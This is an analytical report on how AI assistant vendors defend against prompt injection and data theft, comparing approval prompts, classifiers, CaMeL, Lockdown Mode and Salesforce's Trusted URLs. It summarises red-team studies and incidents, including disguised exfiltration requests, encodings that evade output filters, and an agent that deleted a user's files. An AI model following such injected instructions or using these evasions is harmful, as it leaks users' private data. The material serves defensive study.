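### The same actions compared

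The table covers four actions. "Undated" means that the vendor's page has no publication date.

| Action | Product | What happens by default | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Outlook, Draft with Copilot | The user sends the draft herself | Microsoft, July 2025 |
| | Copilot Cowork | Asks, except for messages to the user herself | PromptArmor, May 2026 |
| | Mistral Work | Asks | Mistral AI, undated |
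| | Muse | Asks | Fast Company Middle East, 2026 |
| Buy something | Dots, with ChatGPT Wallet | The user confirms each purchase with her face or fingerprint | OpenAI, 13 November 2026 |
| | Dots, on other websites | Asks before a payment or booking | Xcelcor, 3 December 2026 |
| | Muse | Asks | Fast Company Middle East, 2026 |
| Run code that reaches the internet | Codex | Apparently no access until the developer grants it | OpenAI, February 2026, updated June 2026 |
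| | ChatGPT Canvas | Asks about unexpected communication | OpenAI, 11 March 2026 |
| | Claude Cowork | Allows listed domains only | Willison, 14 January 2026 |
| Write to a connected service | ChatGPT | Makes low-risk changes without asking; may ask about others or refuse them | OpenAI, undated |
| | ChatGPT workspace agents | Asks, unless the agent's author has changed this | OpenAI, undated |
| | Mistral Work | Asks | Mistral AI, undated |
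| | Muse | Asks about sensitive changes; makes others if already authorised | Axios, 8 September 2026 |

Vendors largely agree that an assistant should ask before spending money or sending email. They differ more on whether it should ask before running generated code or making small changes to connected services, where asking every time would annoy users most.

### Do people read the prompts?

The best argument for approval prompts is that the user knows what she asked for. If she asked for a summary and the assistant proposes to email her invoices to a stranger, she can refuse without understanding prompt injection. Prompts can also catch an assistant's own mistakes. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac.

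The objection to asking users to approve every action is that they stop reading the prompts. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to Techlicious. Anthropic says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Meta executives gave Axios the same reason for not asking about every small action.

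Browser warnings are an older comparison. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt in which Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about a site's secure connection.

The 93% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Most prompts concern actions the user wanted, so a careful user would approve most of them too. If one prompt in a thousand came from an attack, somebody who read every prompt and refused only that one would still approve 99.9% of them. The total approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests people approve, which is what matters. An experiment could measure this by mixing harmful requests with ordinary ones. The Chrome figure comes a little closer, because every warning meant the browser had found something wrong, but badly configured websites cause many of those warnings.

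Users are likely to approve prompts routinely, because people use an agent to avoid small chores and each prompt is one. On its help page, Todoist answers customers who ask whether they can turn off ChatGPT's prompts. Users can make the prompts less frequent, sometimes from the prompt itself, where ChatGPT may offer to allow all future low-risk actions or, on some personal accounts, to permanently stop asking about the app's supported actions. A user in a hurry can therefore weaken this protection with one click. To limit the risk, OpenAI does not offer the permanent option to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review.

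Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt leaves out the harmful part. If a Cowork user had been asked to approve a Teams message to herself, she would probably have agreed, unless the prompt had also shown where the message's images came from.

Vendors can reduce the number of approval prompts by running code in a sandbox. If a program can't reach the internet or any file outside its own folder, the software doesn't need to ask the user about each command it runs there. It can ask only when the program tries to cross that boundary, as Canvas does, and users may take prompts more seriously when they are rare.

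Digital Applied argues that the choice between asking and acting should depend on whether the user can undo the action. By that rule, the assistant could put the flour delivery in Ruth's calendar without asking, because she can delete a wrong entry. It would have to ask before doing anything that might send her data to an outsider, because she can't get the data back. The rule would also have required Cowork to ask before messaging its user, but only if Microsoft had realised that those messages could send data out.

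## How well do default defences against prompt injection hold up in tests?

Approval prompts rely on the user to catch actions that the assistant should never have proposed. Vendors also try to stop the model from following injected instructions. These defences are probabilistic, so their value depends on how often they fail. Failure rates vary widely between tests, depending mostly on how hard the attacker tries.

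### Instructions, markings, classifiers and training

The simplest defence is a line in the system prompt telling the model not to follow instructions in documents. Microsoft writes such prompts for its own products and publishes templates for other developers.

Microsoft's Spotlighting also changes the untrusted text, in one of three ways. When Ruth asks for a summary of her supplier's email, software using the "delimiting" mode puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the email. In "datamarking" mode, it puts a special character between the words. In "encoding" mode, it converts the whole email into a code the model can decode, such as base64. In every mode, the software uses the system prompt to explain the marking and instruct the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

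If the delimiter were always the same, an attacker could write a fake closing marker halfway through the email to make the rest seem to come from somewhere else. A random marker makes this hard, and datamarking leaves no unmarked stretch of text to imitate. Encoding separates the email most clearly, but the model has to decode it correctly before summarising it. Microsoft says the modes differ in how easy they are to add, how well they prevent injections and how much they affect the model's work. All of them depend on the model following the system prompt.

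Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a separate classifier that looks for injections in incoming text before they can influence the reply. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. Prompt Shields only detects attacks, so the product's own software has to block the text or respond in some other way. Microsoft has also developed TaskTracker, which looks for injections in the model's internal activity instead of in the wording.

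OpenAI is sceptical of products that screen an agent's input this way, often sold as "AI firewalls". It says they usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, an email might contain a request for Ruth's assistant to send staff details to a compliance website. A classifier given only the email can't check whether her bakery uses that website. OpenAI puts more emphasis on training the model to refuse.

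### Attackers who keep trying

A fixed list of attacks doesn't test these defences against an attacker who rewords a failed attack and tries again. Microsoft therefore ran LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which more than 800 people tried to beat prompt injection defences, and released the data, which includes over 370,000 prompts. These figures don't measure how often the attacks worked.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated attacker could extract three made-up secrets from a chatbot's system prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the attacker and the chatbot, with its built-in safety filters off. In each round, the attacker sent ten messages, scored the replies and rewrote the most successful messages for the next round, while also trying new approaches. Each attack ended after 500 rounds or when a reply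 scored at least 0.9 out of 1, the value of all three secrets together.

| Defence | Round in which the attacker reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Pattern filter and classifier on the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's messages as data | 84 |
| System prompt ranked above the user's messages | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt | 277 |
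| All of the above together | Not in 500 rounds |
| Output filter, alone or with all of the above | Not in 500 rounds |

The order of the first five may be partly luck, since each seems to have faced only one long campaign. For most of a campaign, the attacker got nothing or stray phrases from the system prompt, and then got nearly everything in a single round. None of the five had reached 0.9 after 25 rounds, so a shorter test would have made them look much safer.

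The output filter blocked any reply that contained text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring program also searched replies for the exact text of the secrets, so both it and the filter would have missed a secret written backwards.

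The weaker defences worked better together than their individual results would suggest. Without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.1, less than the 0.3 for a single secret.

In another test, Deep and colleagues had each model attack a copy of itself, with the models' standard safety settings on and no further defences. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took up to 300. Claude may therefore have been a better defender, a worse attacker or both.

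These were direct injections, in which the attacker typed to the chatbot and saw every reply. Someone who emails Ruth normally sees none of her assistant's replies. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and their abstract recommends the company's tools.

### The same request in different words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested indirect injection. Their agent had to summarise a web page while holding a made-up secret that it was told to send only to one trusted server. Its tools recorded requests without sending anything. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret when it read a clean page and leaked it when it read the attacker's version.

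Rahman and Kim tested whether prompt injection could make six models leak a secret to an outside server. OpenAI's gpt-4o, now an old model, resisted ten types of openly worded attack in all 200 trials. The researchers then disguised the leak as a routine technical step, such as adding a checksum, or gave the outside server a name resembling the trusted one. Across all the disguises, gpt-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials, and with two of them it leaked every time. Five of the six models leaked far more often when the request was disguised. The sixth, mistral:7b, already leaked in 26% of trials with openly worded requests, and its leak rate hardly changed.

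When the order to keep the secret was removed, the leak rate under the disguised attacks went from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the variation between runs. Rahman and Kim infer that the model carried out the injected step because it treated the step as part of its task, not because the attacks overcame a refusal.

Small changes in wording greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. Five versions of the checksum disguise had success rates from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have about a 96% chance of success, but this estimate applies only to someone who starts from a disguise already known to work. Five versions of another disguise averaged 14%, and thirteen disguises written from scratch failed in all 130 trials. A published attack that works is therefore useful to other attackers, who can adapt it with little effort.

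Several defences looked good until Rahman and Kim changed the test slightly:

- A longer rule told gpt-4o not to sign, encode, log or pass on the secret "in any form". Leaks fell to zero in 120 trials. Without the words "in any form", they rose to 48.8%.
- A filter searched outgoing requests for the exact secret. When the page told the model to encode the secret first, leaks fell only from 56.7% to 50%. An improved filter that could undo those encodings stopped them all, then missed a new encoding in every trial. The output filter that Deep and colleagues tested would presumably have the same weakness.
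- SecAlign is a version of a small Llama model whose developers trained it to resist injections. It resisted a standard attack in all 20 trials, but leaked in 32.5% of trials with the disguised ones. The ordinary Llama model leaked in 21.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. SecAlign's training covered text tasks, not tools, so this was a harder test than its developers had prepared it for.

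A separate classifier did better. Rahman and Kim asked gpt-4o-mini only to judge whether a page contained instructions to disclose or transmit a secret, and it flagged all 80 disguised attacks and no clean pages. They call this result an upper bound. The classifier's prompt listed the behaviours to look for, and nobody tailored the attacks to evade it, so the result doesn't refute OpenAI's complaint about AI firewalls.

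The researchers also tried four of the attacks on the ChatGPT product, which leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. With a sample that small, the true leak rate could still be as high as 7.4%. They couldn't tell whether the result was due to a newer model, a classifier, a stricter system prompt or something else. They checked only whether the secret appeared in the reply, and they connected no email or files, so the test didn't cover leaks like ShadowLeak. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a finished product by tests of a bare model.

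### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In another card that month, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. These comparisons with earlier models don't show how often either model fails.

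Some earlier cards gave success rates, at least one of them for attacks that adapted to the defence. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 2.09%.

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Across 19 scenarios, single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview and about 18% against Opus 4.6. Even with 100 attempts, the rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero. According to VentureBeat, persistent attackers got past Opus 4.6's defences more than half the time.

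*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's October tests, GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern in an earlier model. The lower score is the relevant one for Ruth's assistant, which faces indirect injection. It is unclear whether OpenAI's attackers adapted to the model's defences. If they used a fixed set of attacks, a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 2.87% of the time.

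Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* compares Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with other models on LivePI, a benchmark from May 2026. Attacks succeeded 29.6% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are averages. In the group chat part of the benchmark, attacks succeeded every time against all five models listed in Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*. A low average therefore doesn't mean an assistant is safe when it reads group chats, though fifteen cases is a small sample and newer models may have improved.

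Developers choose most of the tests in their own cards. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated Opus 4.6. Outside benchmarks avoid some of these problems, although developers can still choose which benchmarks to mention.

### From one attempt to a hundred

A defence that stops 99% of attacks will probably let at least one through if an attacker makes enough independent attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

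Real attempts usually aren't independent. If the model always rejects a particular wording, sending it 100 times achieves nothing. The Mythos Preview result may reflect this. A 0.1% success rate per attempt would give a nearly 10% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, but the reported rate was still near zero.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who learns from failures. The attacking program in Deep and colleagues' experiment was much more likely to succeed in its two-hundredth round than in its first, because it had the chatbot's earlier responses to work from. An attacker who wants Ruth's data may be able to test hundreds of emails on his own account with the same assistant and send her only the one that worked, so her mailbox would show a single attempt.

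The meaning of a success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded and they were independent, 200 attempts on each would break about 56% of scenarios. The model is far safer if 0.41% is the share of scenarios that broke at any point in 200 attempts. An attacker who doesn't care whose data he steals can also send one email each to 100,000 people. At a 1% success rate, he would succeed against about 1,000 of them.

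### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Some designs limit what a hijacked model can do by controlling what input it receives. CaMeL, for example, divides the work between a planner and a reader. If Ruth asks her assistant to put the delivery date from her supplier's latest email in her calendar, the planner receives her request but not the email, and writes the steps: find the email, get the date, add it to the calendar. The reader receives the email but has no tools, and only returns the date. An injection in the email can make the reader return a false date, but can't add a step that sends Ruth's invoices to a stranger, because the planner never receives the email.

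This guarantee assumes that the software keeps the two apart, that the reader holds nothing secret and that the planner can work out the steps in advance. If Ruth asks the assistant to "do whatever the supplier needs", the steps depend on the email, so the assistant either can't help her or has to let the email influence the plan.

Rahman and Kim built a simplified version of CaMeL without the interpreter that tracks how data may be used. They report no leaks in 100 trials of openly worded attacks, 80 of disguised attacks and 30 with a new encoding, though they mention one planner error in 100 trials. The agent still produced a useful summary in nine of ten trials with clean pages. Ten trials is very few, and summarising a page is an easy case because the plan doesn't depend on what the page contains. Rahman and Kim note that usefulness fell substantially more in CaMeL's own evaluation on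 tasks where the plan does depend on the content.

Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control, an established security technique in which software labels data and applies those labels to anything derived from it. The software could label Ruth's bank balance as private and refuse to send anything derived from it to a stranger. Encoding the balance wouldn't help the attacker, because the software tracks where the data came from rather than searching for the number. Microsoft describes FIDES as a deterministic way to prevent indirect prompt injection.

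The guarantee holds only if the rules are sound and the software labels each source correctly and tracks every route the data takes. A vendor can feasibly do this, but an outsider adding a filter to a finished product cannot. Cautious labelling also makes the product less useful. Once a model has read both the supplier's email and Ruth's accounts, the software may have to treat everything the model writes as both untrusted and private, and so block a reply to the supplier that contains nothing sensitive. Rahman and Kim recommend tracking data in this way where an agent must be able to contact many destinations, but they did not test it.

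Microsoft also worked with other companies and research institutes on design patterns for agents. Microsoft says these can deterministically mitigate injections "in specific scenarios". For example, a bakery's customer-service bot might choose from a fixed menu of actions, such as opening the order page or the refund page, without reading any outside text afterwards. This would block injections, but the bot also couldn't read an email and decide what to do about it. A general assistant has to do that, so a vendor could use such a pattern for some features but not for the whole product.

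An allow-list of destinations is simpler than any of these designs. It also stopped every attack in Rahman and Kim's test because the attacker's server was not on the list, as in the eBay experiment.

### Is 99% a failing grade?

In September 2025, *The Economist* argued that AI engineers should work more like Victorian bridge builders, who built in extra strength because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. Willison agreed that language models are unpredictable but thought this was the wrong approach to security, where "99% is a failing grade". Extra strength can make up for chance flaws in iron, but an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that get through. To prevent data theft, he would break the lethal trifecta instead.

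Microsoft's reply, in effect, is that imperfect defences still make attacks harder. Deep and colleagues' experiment with combined defences supports this. The attacker beat each defence on its own within 277 rounds, but did not extract a complete secret in 500 rounds against the combination. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts also gives the vendor more chances to notice and respond.

Layered defences help less when one trick defeats several of them. If three defences each miss 10% of attacks independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But an email that reads like an ordinary business request may defeat both a classifier and the model's own defences for the same reason. The email in the EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's classifier this way, and Copilot then followed its instructions.

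Willison has the better argument when a deterministic restriction is available and the harm is irreversible. If software can stop Ruth's bank details from reaching a stranger, a model that refuses 99% of the time is no substitute. His argument is weaker for harms that no such restriction covers. An allow-list can't detect a false delivery date, and neither can CaMeL's planner. If the supplier's email has been tampered with, Ruth's only protection may be a model that detects the contradiction between the date and last week's order.

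## Which strict protections are optional, and who can turn them off?

Vendors ship some of their strictest protections off by default. Depending on the product, they can be turned on by the user, an administrator at the user's company or the developer who built the product.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an opt-in ChatGPT setting that blocks or limits many of the ways a hijacked model could send data out. OpenAI launched it on 13 February 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones (The Hacker News, 2026), and to Business accounts that small companies set up themselves.

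OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page explains that the setting is meant to stop data from leaving, which is the last stage of a theft. It doesn't try to stop prompt injection, so an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, which may be old or missing |
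| Images | ChatGPT may leave them out of ordinary replies and can't fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate images |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Canvas | Programs can't use the network, and the user can't approve an exception |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but can work on files the user uploads |
| Connected apps, on personal and self-serve accounts | The mode blocks live access and changes that conflict with its protections |
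| Memory, file uploads, sharing a conversation, use of chats for training | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

Lockdown Mode's browsing rule is stricter than Safe Url, which still lets a model leak information through its choice of which public page to open. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT opens OpenAI's stored copy of the page, so the outside server never receives a request that could reveal that choice. But the copy may be out of date, so a user who asks for this morning's wheat price may get last week's.

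Lockdown Mode also removes the prompt that lets users approve network access from Canvas, so they can't approve a leak by mistake. OpenAI's list of restrictions doesn't include ordinary links in replies, so users presumably still depend on Safe Url's warning before they click one.

Lockdown Mode adds no protection in Codex, an exception that is easy to miss. PromptArmor showed in April that Codex could leak a user's email. OpenAI fixed that flaw, but the developer still has to restrict Codex's network access separately.

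OpenAI expects Lockdown Mode to reduce the risk of data theft substantially but doesn't guarantee that it will prevent theft. Data could still leave through apps that remain enabled, combinations of features that OpenAI did not foresee, or new techniques. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point got data out of ChatGPT with the mode on. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026 and that Check Point tested the fix. The software that enforces the mode's rules had a bug, as Copilot's code interpreter did, even though OpenAI calls the mode deterministic.

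### Personal accounts and managed workspaces

On a personal or self-serve account, users can turn on Lockdown Mode in the security settings. They can also turn it off for a single chat, from a label beside the text box or from the chat's menu, and it stays on in their other chats.

This is convenient, but she will probably use it when she wants ChatGPT to read live web pages, which is when she is most exposed to strangers' text. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect memory, so a fact that ChatGPT saved in a protected chat could presumably come up in an unprotected one, where a hijacked model has more ways to send it out.

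In a managed workspace, an organisation's administrators control Lockdown Mode. They create a Lockdown Mode role and assign people or groups to it. This role overrides any other role that permits a blocked feature, so an employee gets the feature back only if a workspace owner removes her from the Lockdown Mode role. OpenAI's instructions for managed workspaces don't mention a switch for individual chats.

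Administrators also choose which apps these employees can use and what each app may do. OpenAI advises them not to allow any action in an app they don't trust, and to allow changes in a trusted app only when they are confident that nobody untrustworthy will see them. Reading from a trusted app is less risky because it doesn't change anything, although it can expose private data to a hijacked model. Writing is riskier because strangers may see the result. A comment that ChatGPT posts on a public page, for example, can leak data just as an image address can.

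How strict Lockdown Mode is in a managed workspace depends on the administrator. On a free personal account, the mode blocks app actions that conflict with its protections. In a managed workspace, it doesn't automatically disable every app, so a company that leaves one enabled could have a leak that Lockdown Mode would prevent on a free personal account.

### Elevated Risk labels

A vendor can warn users about a risky feature instead of blocking it. When OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode, it also began putting an "Elevated Risk" label on some existing features of ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser that use the network. The label usually comes with an explanation of the risk, most often prompt injection, and the user can then decide whether to turn on the feature.

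The label also has a legal purpose. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* states that these features are optional early access, not covered by the standard warranties for the company's finished services, and that users should turn them on only if they understand and accept the additional risk. A developer who gives Codex network access therefore accepts some of that risk.

Unlike an approval prompt, the label appears when users turn on a feature, so they may have forgotten it by the time an injected instruction misuses that feature. But they see it while already thinking about the setting, and it doesn't interrupt them later, so they have less reason to start ignoring it.

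In its February announcement, OpenAI said it would remove a label once it determined that better security had "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". The help page says only that OpenAI "may" do so. OpenAI makes this decision itself, and neither page gives a threshold, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. A threshold would mean little unless OpenAI also specified how it would test for attacks. OpenAI may also add labels to other features as risks change.

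### Salesforce's Trusted URLs

After the ForcedLeak flaw, Salesforce made its Trusted URLs setting compulsory for AI agents. Customers already had this setting, a list of the outside sites that their Salesforce pages may use. Enforcement for agents began on 8 September 2025, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Agents can use Salesforce's own standard addresses by default, and a customer's administrator has to approve any others.

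PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* reports that when an agent's reply contains an address that isn't on the list, the Salesforce web app replaces the address with a short notice before displaying the reply. It does this for images, links and addresses inside formatting code, so it is stricter than Gemini, which removes only links that Google considers unsafe.

PromptArmor examined only Agentforce's chat inside the web app. An agent that can send messages or change records needs other controls.

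To add an exception, an administrator enters the site's address and chooses what Salesforce pages may load from it, such as images. This requires permission both to customise the application and to modify all data, so ordinary employees can't do it. The exception applies throughout the company's Salesforce account, so a site approved for an agent also becomes available to other pages, and a site approved years ago for an ordinary page is presumably now available to agents. The exception lasts until an administrator deletes it or, as Salesforce explains, suspends it by clearing the "Active" box.

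One trusted-URL entry can cover every subdomain of a site, but PromptArmor advises against such entries if strangers can publish anything there. Even approving a single domain can be risky. Agentforce Coworker, a newer agent in beta testing, also removes addresses by default, and Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains how to approve a source of outside data. Its example is docs.google.com, the domain that let an attacker collect Superhuman users' email through Google Forms. An administrator who needs links to Google documents can reduce this risk by approving the domain without allowing images from it.

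Salesforce now also requires confirmation by default for ten standard Agentforce actions, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and updating a customer's contact details (*Security Advisories*, August 2025). It only recommends a confirmation step for actions that customers build themselves.

Other Salesforce protections remain opt-in. Data masking replaces details such as names and card numbers with placeholders before text reaches the model, so a hijacked model can't leak the originals. An administrator has to turn it on and choose what to mask. Salesforce also offers a prompt injection detector in beta, but PromptArmor warns that Salesforce appears to train AI on the data of customers who turn on the detector.

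### Settings at Anthropic, Microsoft and smaller vendors

The strictest control on Claude's fetch tool is a list of allowed domains, and Anthropic lets developers decide whether to use one. Willison considers such a list much stronger than the default rule against fetching addresses that Claude composes itself. Developers set the list in the tool description their software sends to Anthropic, so they can use one list for tasks that involve private files and another for general research. Their users may never know whether there is a list.

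In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, an administrator can either allow images and links in agents' replies or block them all, according to Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs*. The setting applies to an environment (a separate area for a company's agents and data) or to a group of environments. If content is blocked, users see a message that their organisation's policy restricts it. The page doesn't state which option is the default.

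Copilot Studio administrators can also send agents' web traffic through a filter, which they can switch on for each environment or group. A rule in preview lets them specify which connectors agents may use. Microsoft 365 Copilot users have their own setting for web content if their organisation allows web search. Microsoft planned to extend this setting to more Copilot apps in July 2026.

The protection a link filter provides depends on its settings, as products from two smaller vendors show. Glean, which sells an AI assistant for searching company data, lets administrators remove untrusted links or flag them for review. If they choose flagging, Glean returns the reply unchanged and records the link, so a reviewer may find out about a leak only after it has happened. Jitterbit's App Builder, a tool for making business software, starts with an empty allow-list, so every outside link is unclickable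 until someone adds its address. However, a single asterisk in the list turns off the filter completely.

| Setting | Initial state | Who can change it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode, personal and self-serve accounts | Off | The user | For one chat, or until she changes the main setting |
| Lockdown Mode, managed workspaces | Off | Administrators | While the employee has the role |
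| Salesforce's Trusted URLs for agents | On since September 2025 | Administrators with two permissions can add exceptions | Until someone deletes or suspends the exception |
| Allowed domains in Claude's fetch tool | No list | The developer | For the requests that include the list |
| Images and links in Copilot Studio | Not stated | Administrators | Until an administrator changes it |
| Allowed links in Jitterbit App Builder | On, with an empty list | Whoever manages the list | Until someone edits the list |

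### A web search setting that left web access on

Turning off web search does not always stop an assistant from contacting outside websites. Atlassian's AI agent, Rovo, works with the company's project-tracking tool Jira and its document tool Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, found that when an administrator turned off web search for a whole organisation, Rovo still had a separate tool that opened web pages. A hijacked Rovo could use that tool to send Jira tickets and Confluence documents to an outsider without asking the user.

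Rovo also had no rule like Claude's against opening web addresses that the model had composed. Such a rule, on by default, would have stopped this leak even with web search on. PromptArmor found that Rovo displayed images from the model's replies, which could also leak data, and an administrator would hardly expect a web search setting to prevent that.

PromptArmor reported the flaws on 23 May. Atlassian assigned a case number but then stopped communicating, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. In the meantime, an organisation that had turned off web search had a false sense of safety. A user who reopened the chat later would see no sign that data had left.

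Atlassian named its setting after the one feature it controlled. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode has a much broader name, but it doesn't apply to Codex's network access. OpenAI lists the exceptions on its help page, where a careful administrator can find them. But to be sure a setting works, an administrator would have to turn it on and check which requests the assistant can still make.

### Should strict settings be the default?

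When OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode, it said the mode was intended for a small group of users with high security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. It wrote that the mode "is not necessary for most users". By June it was also recommending the mode to people who wanted a more cautious ChatGPT when working with sensitive information.

In *5th June 2026*, Willison (2026) welcomed the mode but argued that its existence implies ChatGPT's default protection is weak. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, replied that the mode is not meant for everyone.

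The best argument for a strict default is that the people who most need one are unlikely to look for it, as Microsoft found with multifactor authentication. An executive may have a security team to turn on Lockdown Mode for her, but Ruth has no one to do it. OpenAI's description of the intended users fits an expensive attack on one prominent person, but it fits less well when an attacker sends an injected email to everyone he can, because Ruth's mailbox also contains invoices and bank details. Salesforce seems to accept this reasoning for security settings in general, since it began enforcing stronger ones for all its customers in June 2026.

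However, Lockdown Mode turns off much of what people use ChatGPT for, so a smaller share of users would probably keep it on than kept multifactor authentication. Someone who turned it off to check a train time might still have it off when she connects her mailbox a month later. The benefit is also reduced because ChatGPT without Lockdown Mode still has Safe Url, sandboxes and a model that OpenAI has trained to resist injections.

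Salesforce could make its list compulsory more easily than OpenAI could make Lockdown Mode the default. An Agentforce agent works mainly with a company's own records, so an administrator can list the few outside sites the agent needs. Nobody could write such a list for everything people ask ChatGPT to look up, and most personal users have no administrator to maintain one.

But a vendor can apply these restrictions separately. Google's sanitizer removes external images for every Gemini user, with no setting. OpenAI could apply parts of Lockdown Mode only where a theft is possible. For instance, once ChatGPT had read Ruth's email, the software could limit it to stored web pages for the rest of that chat, unless she used the one-chat switch to turn the restriction off. A separate chat about bread recipes would work as before. However, memory can bring private facts into a chat that has no connection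 to her mailbox. OpenAI would have to restrict those chats too, or accept that a hijacked model could leak whatever ChatGPT remembers about her.

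## What do restrictive defaults break, and how has that slowed their adoption?

OpenAI could apply parts of Lockdown Mode to everyone, but each part would break something that somebody uses. OpenAI describes the mode as reducing risk "at the expense of disabling or limiting some useful features". Such restrictions take features away from users, disrupt their working habits and show them more warnings. They also break developers' integrations and leave administrators with exceptions to maintain.

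### Lost features and broken integrations

Vendors usually know which features their restrictions remove. In Lockdown Mode, for example, personal users lose Deep Research, Finances in ChatGPT, and shopping agents. Restrictions can also disrupt how people work. Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this "a safe default" but acknowledges that it stopped people from starting a large task and walking away.

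Broken integrations are harder to predict, because the vendor doesn't know everything that outside developers have built. When OpenAI began checking image addresses in December 2023, some custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that developers set up for a particular purpose, stopped showing images. *Image Renderings in custom GPT's*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, contains several complaints. In another thread, *How I Solved the GPT Image Display Glitch*, a developer reported that characters' portraits had displayed normally for a month and then disappeared. After much testing, the developer worked out that a portrait appeared only if its address had already come up in the conversation, and that storing the address in an uploaded file wasn't enough.

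An OpenAI employee replied that images don't work well when the model writes or completes the image address. He advised developers to use an action (a call from the custom GPT to the developer's own server) that returns the whole address. This was reasonable security advice, since an address the model writes can carry private data. Some developers in the thread said they already did this and still got no image.

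Two years later, images returned by actions stopped displaying too. In the thread *Did something change?*, a developer reported that ChatGPT now refused to show a publicly accessible image from his server. Another dated the problem to 13 December, apparently in 2025, and added that users now had to confirm every outgoing link. Nobody in the thread could find documentation of the change. One developer checked his server's logs and found that OpenAI had not requested the image.

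The Safe Url check, which OpenAI described on 28 January 2026, would explain this, because it looks up the address in the crawler's records without opening the page. Suppose Ruth's flour supplier has a custom GPT that charts her past orders. The supplier's server creates each chart at a new address that no crawler has seen, so the check treats the address as unverified. A rule like the one in Claude's fetch tool would accept the address because it came from the developer's own tool.

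Connectors have broken as well. In *Custom MCP connector no longer showing all tools as enabled*, developers who hadn't changed anything found that ChatGPT could no longer use their tools. An OpenAI employee said that Pro subscribers now had to turn on Developer Mode, and that the company was still updating its documentation.

Other developers have trouble finding out what rule they broke. *Intermittent ChatGPT MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks* describes a file connector whose harmless requests sometimes failed and later succeeded unchanged. In *MCP: tool calls blocked by OpenAI*, a user of the home-automation system Home Assistant couldn't get ChatGPT to request the date and time from his system. In both cases, OpenAI blocked the request before it reached the user's server, so the server's logs contained nothing to investigate.

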